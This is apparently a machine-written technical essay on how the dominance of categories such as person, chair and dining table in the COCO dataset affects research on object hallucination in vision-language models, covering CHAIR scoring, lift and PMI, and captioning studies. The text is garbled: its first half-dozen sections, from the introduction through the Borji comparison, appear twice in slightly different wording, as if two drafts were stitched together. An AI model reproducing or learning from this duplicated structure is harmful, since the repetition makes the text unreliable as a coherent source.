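# How COCO's dominant categories shape findings about object hallucination

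## Object hallucination and the make-up of COCO

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, usually with an image encoder joined to a language model. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about them and describe surroundings to users who cannot see. Object hallucination is an error in which the model states or confirms that an object is in an image when it is not. Given a photograph of a kitchen worktop with a kettle and a bowl of fruit, a model might hallucinate a table and chairs, producing the caption "a bowl of fruit on a dining table with two chairs".

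Researchers have found that models hallucinate common objects more often than rare ones, and that they favour objects that usually accompany something in the image, such as a chair where there is a table. Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, COCO (Common Objects in Context), a 2014 collection of everyday photographs. Its annotators outlined objects from eighty categories and wrote five captions for every image. People appear in more than half of the labelled photographs, far more than chairs, cars or dining tables do, and many of the categories often appear together. It is therefore hard to tell whether the patterns in hallucination come from the models or from COCO.

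### Three readings of the finding

The finding that models hallucinate frequent, co-occurring objects could be an effect of measurement. A benchmark that relies on COCO's labels can only count a hallucination if the object belongs to one of the eighty categories. If a model invents a curtain, a lamp and a chair, only the chair is counted. Category frequency alone can also produce some of the pattern. A program that never looks at the image and mentions each category at random, as often as it occurs in the dataset, would mention a person in about 55% of its captions and be wrong in 45% of those, so about a quarter of its captions would contain a hallucinated person. The equivalent figures are just under 10% for chairs and 4.5% for benches. The program's errors would follow COCO's frequency order even though it had learned no link between one object and another. A pattern in a real model's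 errors is therefore informative only to the extent that it departs from this base rate.

Models may also hallucinate some objects more often because of a bias they learned from COCO. Developers have trained many captioning and vision-language models on COCO's captions, or on visual instruction data (image, question and answer examples for fine-tuning) that researchers built from COCO's images. A model trained on thousands of COCO images of dining tables with chairs around them may mention chairs even when an image shows only a table. If so, the errors are real, but the objects that models hallucinate most often are specific to training on COCO.

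Alternatively, models may have a general tendency to follow whatever their training data makes likely, which researchers happened to study using COCO. A model trained on different data would then make the same kind of error with different objects.

All three readings are compatible with a hallucinated chair in a COCO photograph, so collecting more such cases cannot distinguish between them. If the tilt towards frequent objects disappears when researchers count every object a model mentions, not just those on COCO's category list, then measurement produced it. Changing the training data while keeping the test images fixed is a better way to separate the other two readings. A model that never trained on COCO-derived data should show little of the pattern if COCO taught it, but should show its own version if the tendency is general. For example, a hallucinated guitarist next to a guitar would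 suggest a general tendency, because guitars are not on COCO's list and COCO could not have supplied that pattern. Each reading may also be partly right, in which case it is more useful to measure how much of the effect remains after each change.

### How COCO's makers chose the categories and the photographs

COCO was created to train and test object detectors, years before anyone used it to study hallucination. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted photographs of objects among other objects, partly hidden or off-centre, because recognition systems at the time did well on clean, centred views and badly on ordinary clutter. This aim influenced both the list of object categories and the choice of images.

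COCO's creators restricted the list to "things", which are objects with separable instances, such as dogs and chairs, and left out "stuff", such as sky, grass and street. They also wanted the names people ordinarily use ("dog" rather than "mammal" or "German shepherd") and excluded parts of objects, such as faces and wheels. They drew candidates from an older detection dataset, PASCAL VOC, and from a list of the 1,200 most common words for visible objects. They also asked several children aged four to eight to name everything they saw indoors and outdoors. They then voted on each of the resulting 272 candidates from 1 to 5, considering how common it was, how useful for applications and how different from the other candidates. They picked categories with high votes while keeping groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture in rough balance, dropped categories for which 5,000 instances would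 be hard to find, and kept all twenty PASCAL categories for compatibility.

COCO's final list had ninety-one categories, but annotators segmented (outlined pixel by pixel) only eighty of them for the 2014 release. The release omits hats, shoes and eyeglasses because they had too many instances, and blenders and hair brushes because they had too few. Mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were left out because they were ambiguous and difficult to label. Plates and desks were left out because annotators confused them with bowls and dining tables. The missing desk category later causes problems in scoring captions. The eighty categories therefore exclude some of the most common objects in the photographs, particularly things people wear.

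The images came from Flickr, where amateurs post photographs with searchable keywords. A search for "dog" tends to return iconic images, with a large dog in the middle of the frame, so Lin and colleagues searched for pairs of categories, such as "dog + car". They noticed that the results usually contained many other categories too. They also paired object categories with forty scene types, twenty indoor and twenty outdoor, which they chose from the SUN dataset because they frequently co-occurred with the objects of interest. Where pairs returned too few photographs, they searched for single categories. Crowd workers removed the iconic images from both the pair and single-category results. The collection came to 328,000 images.

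COCO's makers therefore partly selected for co-occurrence, with mixed effects on natural patterns. A query for "dog + car" brings in a combination that may be fairly unusual on Flickr, which weakens the natural pattern of dogs appearing with sofas and people. The scene queries probably strengthened natural patterns, since a search for a cup in a restaurant also returns tables and chairs. Five of the twenty indoor scenes are places to cook or eat (kitchen, dining room, restaurant, cafeteria, food court). Lin and colleagues remark that iconic views of scenes commonly lack people, so removing such views would tend to raise the share of photographs that contain someone. The rate at which two objects co-occur in COCO can't be taken as their natural rate, and the gap between the two rates probably varies from pair to pair.

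COCO images are crowded. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 3.5 categories and 7.7 instances per image, while PASCAL VOC and the ImageNet detection images both averaged fewer than two categories and three instances. Only 10% of COCO images contain a single category, compared with more than 60% in the other two datasets. This density is useful for studying hallucination because nearly every image contains an object that could prompt a model to wrongly guess that the object's usual companion is there too. A COCO photograph is also more likely to prompt such a guess than a typical snapshot.

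COCO images contain many more co-occurring categories than the photographs in *VizWiz-FewShot* (Tseng, Bell and Gurari, 2022), which people with visual impairments took in order to ask someone what was in front of them. With a hundred categories labelled, these photographs average 2.29 category co-occurrences and 2.17 labelled objects per image, against 8.87 and 7.33 in COCO. The gap is partly due to the different category lists, but close-ups of one thing of interest would explain most of it. Even in *VizWiz-FewShot*, seven of the ten most common pairs join "person" to something else, including rugs, shoes, cups and chairs.

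### Which categories dominate

The size of the skew depends on whether one counts objects or images, since a crowd of twelve people adds twelve objects but only one image. The 2014 training and validation data contain 886,000 segmented objects, of which nearly 270,000, or about 30%, are people. Category frequency, the share of images that contain a category, is more relevant to hallucination because a caption or an answer concerns whether an object is present and rarely how many there are.

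Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue of vision datasets, counts the images in each category for the 2017 edition, which splits the same training and validation photographs differently. The shares below are fractions of the 122,218 images that have at least one label.

| Category | Images | Share of labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 66,808 | 54.7% |
| Chair | 13,354 | 10.9% |
| Car | 12,786 | 10.5% |
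| Dining table | 12,338 | 10.1% |
| Cup | 9,579 | 7.8% |
| Bottle | 8,880 | 7.3% |
| Bowl | 7,425 | 6.1% |
| Handbag | 7,133 | 5.8% |
| Truck | 6,377 | 5.2% |
| Bench | 5,805 | 4.7% |

The table only partly supports the common description of COCO as skewed towards indoor scenes. Chairs, dining tables, cups, bottles and bowls are mostly indoor objects, but cars, trucks and benches are mostly outdoor ones, and cars appear in slightly more images than dining tables do. People and handbags can appear in either setting. The larger imbalance is between people and everything else. "Person" is five times as frequent as "chair", while "chair" is only about twice as frequent as "bench", eight places below it.

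The indoor categories share a common setting. Chairs, tables, cups, bottles and bowls often appear together at meals, so a photograph that contains one of them probably contains others. Cars and trucks also appear together on streets, but the top ten includes fewer street categories. If a model hallucinates mostly chairs, tables and cups, this may have less to do with indoor scenes in general than with the large number of meal photographs in COCO.

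COCO's rarest categories have very few instances. An unofficial count by the GitHub user thelcrysis lists 224 toasters and 197 hair driers, compared with 262,464 people. The user does not state which part of COCO the count covers, but the total for people is close to the official figure, so the order of magnitude is probably right. Any claim about how often models hallucinate rare COCO objects is based on a handful of categories like these, and most objects that are rare in ordinary life are not on COCO's category list.

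### How unusual the skew is

Every large collection of photographs has a few dominant categories, and which ones they are depends heavily on what the annotators had to label. SUN's makers collected images of over 900 types of scene and labelled 3,819 categories, including surfaces. According to Lin and colleagues, the most common are walls (20,213 instances), windows (16,080) and chairs (7,971), while boats have 349 instances and aeroplanes 179. The imbalance is as steep as COCO's, but of SUN's top three categories, only chairs can appear in a COCO-based count, because walls are "stuff" and windows were one of the eleven omissions.

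The same point holds for COCO's own photographs. *Visual Genome* (2016) relabels 108,249 COCO images with a far larger, open set of object names, which annotators supplied by describing regions of each image in their own words. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) lists the ten most common relationships in Visual Genome, which include windows on buildings, clouds in the sky, signs on poles, leaves on trees and men wearing shirts, hats and trousers. Apart from the men, almost none of these objects are on COCO's list. A hallucination study that used Visual Genome's labels for these photographs would begin with windows, shirts and clouds as its "frequent objects", and might reach different conclusions about which objects models hallucinate.

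Open Images, a much bigger Google dataset with bounding boxes for 600 categories, is a better test of whether people and furniture dominate only in COCO, and they dominate there too. Kuznetsova and colleagues count 3,505,362 instances of people, against 257,253 in COCO. People account for a little under a quarter of the 14.6 million boxes in the training images, which is somewhat less than COCO's 30% but still far from an even share. In their list of the ten most common relationships between objects, "chair at table" comes first, followed by "man at table" and "woman at table", and eight of the ten involve a chair, a table or a desk. Some of this comes from the design, since the team defined the possible relationships in advance and used only 57 object categories for them. The labels are also less complete than COCO's. Human experts who checked a sample estimated that 43% of the category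 labels that should be present are present, against a reported 83% for COCO, which has far fewer categories to miss. Still, people sitting at tables are evidently common in photographs that COCO's makers did not choose.

Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, had to deal with this dominance when he set out to enlarge COCO with Open Images photographs of the same eighty categories. He left out people, cars and chairs, which he identifies as COCO's three most frequent classes, to avoid a highly imbalanced result and to limit computation. He discarded every photograph that contained any of the three, even if it also contained objects he wanted, and was left with 261,824 photographs to add.

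Borji then tested two COCO-trained detectors on a validation set made from such photographs. Their errors on COCO were spread almost evenly over four types, but on the new photographs the most common error was clearly reporting an object where the labels have only background. Borji attributes the change to the different kind of image. It looks a lot like hallucination after a change of dataset. But a correct detection of an unlabelled object counts as the same error, so I would be wary of that comparison if Open Images labels are missing as often as the expert check suggests.

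## Object hallucination and the make-up of COCO

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, usually by joining an image encoder to a language model. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about them and describe surroundings to blind users. Object hallucination is an error in which the model states or confirms that an absent object is in an image. For example, a model might caption a photograph of a kettle and a bowl of fruit on a kitchen worktop as "a bowl of fruit on a dining table with two chairs", hallucinating the table and chairs.

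Researchers have found that models hallucinate frequent objects more often than rare ones, and that they favour objects that usually accompany something in the image, such as a chair where there is a table. Much of the evidence comes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a 2014 dataset of everyday photographs. Its annotators outlined objects from eighty categories and wrote five captions for every image. People appear in more than half of the labelled photographs, far more than contain chairs, cars or dining tables, and many of the categories often appear together. It is therefore hard to tell whether the patterns in hallucination are general to models or result from the make-up of COCO.

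### Three readings of the finding

The finding that models hallucinate frequent, co-occurring objects could be an effect of measurement. A benchmark that relies on COCO's labels can only count a hallucination if the object belongs to one of the eighty categories. If a model invents a curtain, a lamp and a chair, only the chair counts. The frequency of each category also affects the count by itself. Suppose a program ignores the image and mentions each category at random, as often as that category occurs in the dataset. It mentions a person in about 55% of its captions and is wrong in 45% of those, so about a quarter of its captions contain a hallucinated person. The same calculation gives just under 10% for chairs and 4.5% for benches. The program's errors follow COCO's frequency order even though it has learned no link between objects. A real model's errors are therefore informative only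 to the extent that they differ from these base rates.

The pattern could also be a bias that models learned from COCO. Many captioning and vision-language models were trained on COCO's captions, or on visual instruction data (image, question and answer examples for fine-tuning) built from its images. A model trained on thousands of COCO images of dining tables with chairs may report chairs around a table that has none. If so, the errors are real, but the objects that models hallucinate most often are specific to COCO.

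Or models may have a general tendency to follow whatever their training data makes likely, which researchers happened to study using COCO. In that case, a model trained on different data would make the same kind of error with different objects.

All three readings are compatible with a hallucinated chair in a COCO photograph, so collecting more such cases cannot show which is right. Changing the category list can help: if the tilt towards frequent objects disappears once researchers count every object a model mentions, the measurement produced it. Changing the training data while keeping the test images fixed is a better way to distinguish the other two readings. A model that never trained on COCO-derived data should show little of the pattern if it comes from training on COCO, but should show its own version if the tendency is general. Researchers could look for a version that COCO's labels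 could not have supplied, such as a hallucinated amplifier next to a guitar, since neither object is on COCO's list. Each reading may also be partly right, in which case it is more useful to measure how much of the effect remains after each change.

### How COCO's makers chose the categories and the photographs

COCO began as a resource for training and testing object detectors. Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) wanted photographs in which objects appear among other objects, partly hidden or off-centre, because the recognition systems of the time did fairly well on clean, centred views but struggled with ordinary clutter. That aim shaped both the list of object categories and the selection of images.

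The COCO team restricted the list to "things", meaning objects with separable instances such as a dog or a chair, and left out "stuff" such as sky, grass and street. They also wanted the names people ordinarily use ("dog" rather than "mammal" or "German shepherd") and excluded parts of objects, such as faces and wheels. They took candidates from an older detection dataset, PASCAL VOC, and from a list of the 1,200 most common words for visible objects, and asked several children aged four to eight to name everything they saw indoors and outdoors. This produced 272 candidates. The team rated each from 1 to 5, considering how common it was, how useful for applications and how different from the other candidates. They picked categories with high ratings while keeping groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture roughly balanced, dropped categories for which 5,000 instances would be hard to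 find, and kept all twenty PASCAL categories for compatibility.

Ninety-one categories survived the selection, but annotators segmented (outlined pixel by pixel) only eighty of them for the 2014 release. Of the eleven left out, hats, shoes and eyeglasses had too many instances to outline, while blenders and hair brushes had too few instances. Mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were ambiguous and difficult to label. Plates were too easy to confuse with bowls, and desks with dining tables (the lack of a desk category later causes trouble in scoring captions). The eighty categories therefore leave out some very common objects in the photographs, including several that people wear.

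The images came from Flickr, where amateurs post photographs with searchable keywords. A search for "dog" tends to return iconic images, with a large dog in the middle of the frame, so Lin and colleagues searched for pairs of categories, such as "dog + car". They noticed that the results typically contained many other categories too. They also paired object categories with forty scene types from the SUN dataset, twenty indoor and twenty outdoor, that frequently co-occurred with the objects of interest. Where pairs returned too few photographs, they searched for single categories. Crowd workers removed the iconic images from the results of both kinds of search. The collection came to 328,000 images.

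COCO's makers therefore selected for some of its co-occurrence, and their choices probably strengthened some patterns and weakened others. A query for "dog + car" returns a combination that may be fairly unusual on Flickr, which would weaken the link between dogs and the things they usually appear with there. The scene queries probably strengthened natural patterns, since a search for a cup in a restaurant also returns tables and chairs. Five of the twenty indoor scenes are places to cook or eat (kitchen, dining room, restaurant, cafeteria, food court). The filtering may also have raised the share of photographs that contain people, because it removed iconic views of scenes, which Lin and colleagues note commonly lack them. COCO's counts therefore don't show how often two objects naturally occur together, and the size of the distortion presumably differs from pair to pair.

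As a result, COCO images are crowded. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 3.5 categories and 7.7 instances per image, while PASCAL VOC and the ImageNet detection images both averaged fewer than two categories and fewer than three instances. Only 10% of COCO images contain a single category, against more than 60% in the other two datasets. This density is useful for studying hallucination because nearly every image contains something that could lead a model to wrongly report an object that usually appears with it. It also means that a COCO photograph gives a model more cues for such errors than many ordinary snapshots do.

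Photographs that people take for their own purposes can contain far fewer objects than COCO's. *VizWiz-FewShot* (Tseng, Bell and Gurari, 2022) labels a hundred categories in photographs that people with visual impairments took to ask someone what was in front of them. These photographs average 2.29 category co-occurrences and 2.17 labelled objects per image, against 8.87 and 7.33 in COCO. The datasets use different category lists, which accounts for some of the gap, but the photographers' habit of taking close-ups of one thing probably explains much of it. Even in these photographs, seven of the ten most common category pairs join "person" to something else, including rugs, shoes, cups and chairs.

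### Which categories dominate

The size of COCO's skew depends on whether one counts objects or images, since a photo of twelve people adds twelve to the first count and one to the second. The 2014 training and validation data contain 886,000 segmented objects, of which nearly 270,000, or about 30%, are people. Category frequency, the share of images that contain a category, is more relevant to hallucination because the error concerns whether an object is present, regardless of how many there are.

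Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue of vision datasets, lists the number of images per category in the 2017 edition, which splits the same number of photographs differently between training and validation. The shares below are out of the 122,218 images that have at least one label.

| Category | Images | Share of labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 66,808 | 54.7% |
| Chair | 13,354 | 10.9% |
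| Car | 12,786 | 10.5% |
| Dining table | 12,338 | 10.1% |
| Cup | 9,579 | 7.8% |
| Bottle | 8,880 | 7.3% |
| Bowl | 7,425 | 6.1% |
| Handbag | 7,133 | 5.8% |
| Truck | 6,377 | 5.2% |
| Bench | 5,805 | 4.7% |

COCO's most frequent categories include both indoor and outdoor objects. Chairs, dining tables, cups, bottles and bowls are mostly found indoors, while cars (which rank third), trucks and benches are mostly found outdoors. People and handbags appear in both settings. The larger imbalance is between people and everything else. "Person" is five times as frequent as "chair", which is only a little more than twice as frequent as "bench", the least frequent of these categories.

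The indoor categories share a common setting, the meal. Chairs, tables, cups, bottles and bowls are all found there, so a photograph that shows one of them probably shows others. Cars and trucks share the street in the same way, but fewer of the top ten categories are street objects. If a model hallucinates mostly chairs, tables and cups, this may have less to do with indoor scenes in general than with the large number of meal photographs in COCO.

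COCO's rarest categories have few instances. In an unofficial count, the GitHub user thelcrysis found 224 toasters and 197 hair driers, compared with 262,464 people, but did not say which part of COCO the count covers. The total for people is close to the official one, so the counts are probably of the right order of magnitude. Any claim about how often models hallucinate rare COCO objects is based on only a few such categories.

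### How unusual the skew is

Large collections of photographs tend to have a few dominant categories, and which ones they are depends heavily on what the annotators had to label. SUN's makers, for example, collected images of over 900 types of scene and labelled 3,819 categories, including surfaces. Lin and colleagues report that the most common are walls (20,213 instances), windows (16,080) and chairs (7,971), while boats have 349 and aeroplanes 179. The imbalance is steep here too, but of the top three categories only chairs could appear in a COCO-based count, because walls are "stuff" and windows were one of the eleven omitted categories.

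The same point holds for COCO's own photographs. *Visual Genome* (2016) relabels 108,249 COCO images with a far larger, open set of object names, taken from annotators' free descriptions of regions in each picture. In *The Open Images Dataset V4*, Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) list the ten most common relationships in Visual Genome, including windows on buildings, clouds in the sky, signs on poles, leaves on trees and men wearing shirts, hats and trousers. Apart from the men, almost none of these objects are among COCO's categories. Someone who studied hallucination in these photographs with Visual Genome's labels would start with windows, shirts and clouds as the "frequent objects", and might reach different conclusions about which objects models hallucinate.

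Open Images, the much bigger dataset that Kuznetsova and colleagues describe, has bounding boxes for 600 categories and is a better test of whether people and furniture dominate only in COCO. They dominate in Open Images too. Kuznetsova and colleagues count 3,505,362 instances of people, against 257,253 in COCO. The Open Images figure is equal to a little under a quarter of the 14.6 million boxes in the training images, which is somewhat less than COCO's 30% but still far from an even spread across categories. In their list of the ten most common relationships, "chair at table" comes first, followed by "man at table" and "woman at table", and eight of the ten involve a chair, a table or a desk. Some of this comes from the design, since the team defined the possible relationships in advance and used only 57 object categories for them. Still, people sitting at tables are evidently common in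 photographs that COCO's makers did not choose.

Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, had to work around this dominance when enlarging COCO with Open Images photographs of the same categories. To avoid a severe imbalance and limit computation, he left out people, cars and chairs, which he identifies as COCO's three most frequent classes. He discarded every Open Images photograph that contained any of the three, even if it also contained a category he wanted, which left 261,824 photographs to add.

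Borji then ran two COCO-trained detectors on a validation set made from Open Images. On COCO itself, their errors fell almost evenly into four types. On the new photographs, the most common error by a clear margin was reporting an object where the labels have only background. Borji attributes the change to the shift in the kind of image. It looks a lot like hallucination after a change of dataset, but missing labels could explain some of it, because a correct detection of an unlabelled object counts as the same error. Kuznetsova and colleagues had experts check a sample of Open Images and estimated that only 43% of the category labels that should be present are present. The reported figure for COCO, which has far fewer categories to miss, is 83%.

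Some objects also appear together very often in datasets other than COCO. *1st Place Solutions for OpenImage2019* (2020), the write-up of a winning entry in an object detection contest, reports that 90.7% of the Open Images training photographs with a guitar also contain a person. When the team's system detected a guitar with high confidence and a person with lower confidence, they raised the confidence of the person. This adjustment is wrong when the photograph shows a guitar and no person, but it is right most of the time, which is a reason to expect any system trained for accuracy to learn something similar, from COCO or any other dataset.

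### Frequency, co-occurrence and lift

Co-occurrence is the presence of two categories in the same image, and the simplest measure of it is a raw count of the images they share. Raw counts have an obvious weakness. A category that appears in over half of all photographs will share many images with nearly everything, whether or not there is any connection. Lift corrects for this by dividing the observed rate of a pair by the rate that would hold if the two categories were independent:

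$$\text{lift}(A,B)=\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

Here $P(A)$ is the category frequency of $A$, and $P(A,B)$ is the share of images that contain both $A$ and $B$. A lift of 1 means the two appear together as often as expected by chance. The logarithm of lift is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is positive for pairs that appear together more often than chance predicts and negative for pairs that do so less often.

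In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 100 contain a dining table. The shares of photographs with tables and with people are close to COCO's.

| Companion of "dining table" | Images with the companion | Images with both | Expected by chance | Lift | PMI (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 550 | 60 | 55 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Fork | 30 | 25 | 3 | 8.33 | 2.12 |

People appear with tables in more images than forks do, 60 compared with 25. Forks rank higher by lift, because a fork is about eight times as likely to appear in a photograph with a table as in one picked at random, while a person is only barely more likely. If people and tables shared only 50 images, "person" would still rank higher by raw count, even though people and tables would then appear together slightly less often than expected by chance.

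This matters for COCO because lift has a ceiling. Two categories cannot share more images than the rarer one has, so the lift of a pair never exceeds 1 divided by the frequency of the more common category. For any pair that includes "person", that is 1/0.547, or about 1.83. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), a replication of work on image classifiers, tabulates COCO training images in which skis appear with a person 2,180 times and without one 29 times. Although skis almost always appear with a person, the lift of the pair is only about 1.8, close to the ceiling but far below the lift of the table and the fork in the example. A study that ranks co-occurring categories by raw count will therefore tend to put "person" near the top of every list, while one that ranks them by lift will tend to put it near the bottom. With raw counts, a finding that models hallucinate co-occurring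 objects may show little more than that they hallucinate frequent objects.

Lift has the opposite fault of exaggerating rare pairs. If two categories each appear in two of 1,000 images and share one of those images, their lift is 250, based on a single photograph. *Using Web Co-occurrence Statistics for Improving Image Categorization* (2013) describes one remedy, which is to discard pairs below a minimum count before computing PMI and then keep only the positive values. Its counts come from a few billion web documents, with no images involved, yet they still link "keyboard" to "monitor" far more closely than to "street". A language model trained on this kind of text may associate tables with chairs before it is exposed to COCO.

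Some researchers use a conditional measure instead. *Seeing without Looking* (2019), on rescoring a detector's output according to context, defines the co-occurrence of two COCO categories as the expected number of instances of one in images that contain the other. This measure depends on direction because a photograph of skis almost always contains people, while only a few per cent of photographs of people contain skis. It also counts instances, so one crowded photograph has as much weight as several with one person each. "Person" therefore scores highly both because people often appear with other objects and because several people often appear together.

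Image classifiers provide some early evidence that these statistics can affect what a model does. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) treated a category as biased by a companion if the two co-occurred frequently (at least 20% of the time, in COCO) and the classifier's predicted probability for the category dropped significantly when the companion was absent. For the twenty most biased pairs, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* reports a mean average precision of 65.0 when the companion was present and 23.9 when it was not. This metric measures how well the classifier ranks images with the object above images without it. The companion's absence does not account for the whole 41-point gap, because selecting the worst pairs guarantees a large gap and average precision also falls when there are fewer positive images to find. These results also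 concern the classifier's failure to find objects that are present, whereas hallucination means reporting objects that are absent.

The replication also included a small experiment in which the researchers removed all 29,332 training images where a biased category appeared with its companion, then retrained the classifier on the remaining 53,451. Precision without the companion rose from 23.9 to 29.0, and precision with it fell from 65.0 to 59.6. Singh and colleagues had found a similar rise but a far steeper fall, to 28.7. The classifier's dependence on companions therefore came partly from COCO's images, which fits the view that models learn their bias from COCO. However, removing all the images that showed the pairs together closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two precision figures.

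## Captioning models trained on COCO, 2018 to 2022

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found that captioning models hallucinate common objects and objects that usually appear with those in the image. They tested models of the mid-2010s, which joined an image encoder to an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that writes a caption one word at a time. The models were trained and tested on COCO. Their error rates tell us little about how often current models hallucinate, but the paper still matters because it introduced the metric CHAIR and gave the first detailed account of which objects captioning models invent. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) still described CHAIR as the prominent metric for object hallucination.

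### How CHAIR scores a caption

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) compares the objects that a caption mentions with those known to be in the image. It has two versions, one for mentions of objects and one for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

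Only COCO's eighty segmented categories count as objects in either formula. The scoring code that Rohrbach and colleagues released splits a caption into words, makes each word singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, ignoring any word that is not on the list. They adapted the list from *Neural Baby Talk* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which had assigned 413 more specific words to the eighty categories by hand. For example, "player", "bride" and "thief" count as "person", "goat" counts as "sheep", and "bagel" counts as "donut".

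Special rules cover phrases that the lookup would otherwise match to the wrong object. Under these rules, "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog, the "baby" in "baby elephant" doesn't count as a person, and "toilet seat" doesn't count as a chair. The rules miss some cases, so an "orange cat" counts as a mention of the fruit, and the back seat of a car counts as a chair.

The code then lists the objects known to be in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues combine the categories that COCO's annotators segmented with those mentioned in the five human-written reference captions. The code finds the caption categories with the same synonym list. A mention counts as hallucinated only if its category is missing from both sources.

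In one of the paper's examples, a model captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The caption mentions a woman (counted as "person"), a cell phone and a bench, but the photograph contains only the first two. One of the three mentions is hallucinated, so CHAIR_i is 0.33, and CHAIR_s is 1 because the caption contains a hallucinated object. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores 0 on both metrics.

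CIDEr, a standard metric of how closely a caption's wording matches the reference captions, gave the caption with the bench 0.87 and the correct one 0.54. Cases like this led Rohrbach and colleagues to propose a new metric, CHAIR. They also asked crowd workers to rate captions of 500 images. CIDEr's correlation with these ratings rose modestly, from 0.28 to 0.32, when the researchers added CHAIR to it.

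### Which models hallucinated, and which objects

Rohrbach and colleagues ran most of their tests on the Karpathy test set, 5,000 COCO photographs that captioning researchers commonly hold out from training. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object. The table gives this share, CHAIR_s, for the six main models. In standard training, a model learns to predict the next word of human captions. CIDEr training then uses reinforcement learning to raise the model's CIDEr score.

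| Model | How it uses the image | CHAIR_s, standard training | CHAIR_s, CIDEr training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | Features of the whole image at every word | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | Features of the whole image, once at the start | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | Attention to parts of the image | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | Attention to parts of the image | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | Attention to regions proposed by a detector | 8.3% | 10.4% |
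| Neural Baby Talk | Slots in the caption filled with detected objects | 7.4% | not tested |

Models that could attend to parts of the image hallucinated less. Neural Baby Talk had the lowest rate, even though TopDown-BB did better on the standard metrics. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that Neural Baby Talk hallucinated less because its detector was trained on COCO's categories, while TopDown-BB's was trained on Visual Genome. CHAIR counts only objects in COCO's categories, so some of Neural Baby Talk's advantage may be specific to this test. Training to optimise CIDEr made three of the five models hallucinate more, probably because CIDEr penalises a wrong object too little when the rest of the sentence is familiar.

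Every model hallucinated furniture more than any other group of objects, and furniture made up 20% to 50% of all hallucinated objects. Outdoor objects, sports equipment and kitchenware were also common. The most hallucinated single category was "dining table" for every model except one, for which it was "person". That exception was a captioner with adversarial training, meaning that it learned to fool a second network trained to tell its captions from human ones.

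Object frequency alone explains these results less well than one might expect. The program from the previous section that ignores the image would hallucinate people far more often than dining tables, but real captioners hallucinate dining tables most often. Models may hallucinate people less because they are good at recognising them. Captioners also learn from human captions, which leave out much of what a photograph contains, so the frequency of "table" in the training captions would be a better base rate than the frequency of dining tables in the images. Rohrbach and colleagues do not compare their ranking with caption frequencies. Their ranking therefore shows that captioners favour some common objects, but not that the chance of hallucinating an object rises with its frequency.

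The evidence on context is more suggestive. The words "sitting" and "top" often came before a hallucinated dining table, as in people "sitting at the table" or luggage "sitting on top of a table". "Kitchen" often preceded a hallucinated sink, and "laying" a hallucinated bed. Captioners also hallucinated certain objects when others were in the image, such as laptops near cats and chairs near dogs. The hallucinated object usually suited the scene, such as a surfboard on a beach, though one caption put a bed in a bathroom.

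Hallucinated objects appeared late in the captions, at about the sixth word of nine on average, so Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that earlier words had triggered some of them. But many captions begin with a person or an animal and end with a place or a piece of furniture, so correctly named tables probably appear late too. Comparing hallucinated tables with correctly named ones would show whether the word "sitting" leads specifically to hallucinated tables or to any mention of a table.

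A test closer to a causal one used a version of TopDown that could not name any COCO object absent from the image. Both versions wrote the same words up to the point where ordinary TopDown hallucinated, and the words that followed differed 47.3% of the time. Sometimes one false object led to another, as when a chair followed an invented cat or a frisbee followed an invented dog. Replacing any word may change the rest of a sentence, so the percentage does not isolate the effect of associations between objects, but the examples show how such an association could turn one mistake into two.

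### Errors that follow the image and errors that follow the words

A captioner might hallucinate a fork because something in the photograph looks like one, or because "fork" is a likely word after "broccoli and a". Rohrbach and colleagues built two comparison models to tell these causes apart. One was an image classifier that used the same visual features as the captioner and produced no text. The other was a language model trained on COCO's captions that predicted each next word without access to the image.

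Image consistency is the probability that the classifier assigns to the hallucinated object. Language consistency is 1 divided by the rank of the hallucinated word in the language model's predictions, so a word in first place scores 1 and a word in fourth place scores 0.25. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", where the fork was absent, the classifier predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork", so the error was more consistent with the language model than with the classifier.

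To see which parts of a captioner mattered, the researchers removed components from TopDown step by step. In this set-up, the full model hallucinated in 10.8% of captions, compared with 14.2% without attention and 25.7% without the features that preserve the image's layout. The versions that hallucinated more tended to make errors the language model would have made, while the better versions made errors closer to the classifier's. The simple FC model's errors also shifted from the language model's towards the classifier's during training, perhaps because it learned to write fluent captions before it learned to use the image.

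This is good evidence that captioning models rely more on learned language patterns when they make weak use of the image. It is weaker evidence about where those patterns come from, because the language model learned them from COCO's captions. A language model with different training might not have put "fork" first. Experiments by Singh and colleagues showed that image classifiers trained on COCO also learn to recognize an object partly by the objects that often appear with it, so an error that matches the classifier's output may still result from a learned co-occurrence.

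### Tables, desks and dining tables

Dining table, the most hallucinated category, is also one of the hardest to score. COCO's eighty categories include dining tables but no desks, coffee tables or side tables, and caption writers call many of these a "table". CHAIR's synonym list maps both "table" and "desk" to "dining table", so a caption that correctly mentions a coffee table can appear to mention a dining table that is missing from COCO's segmentations.

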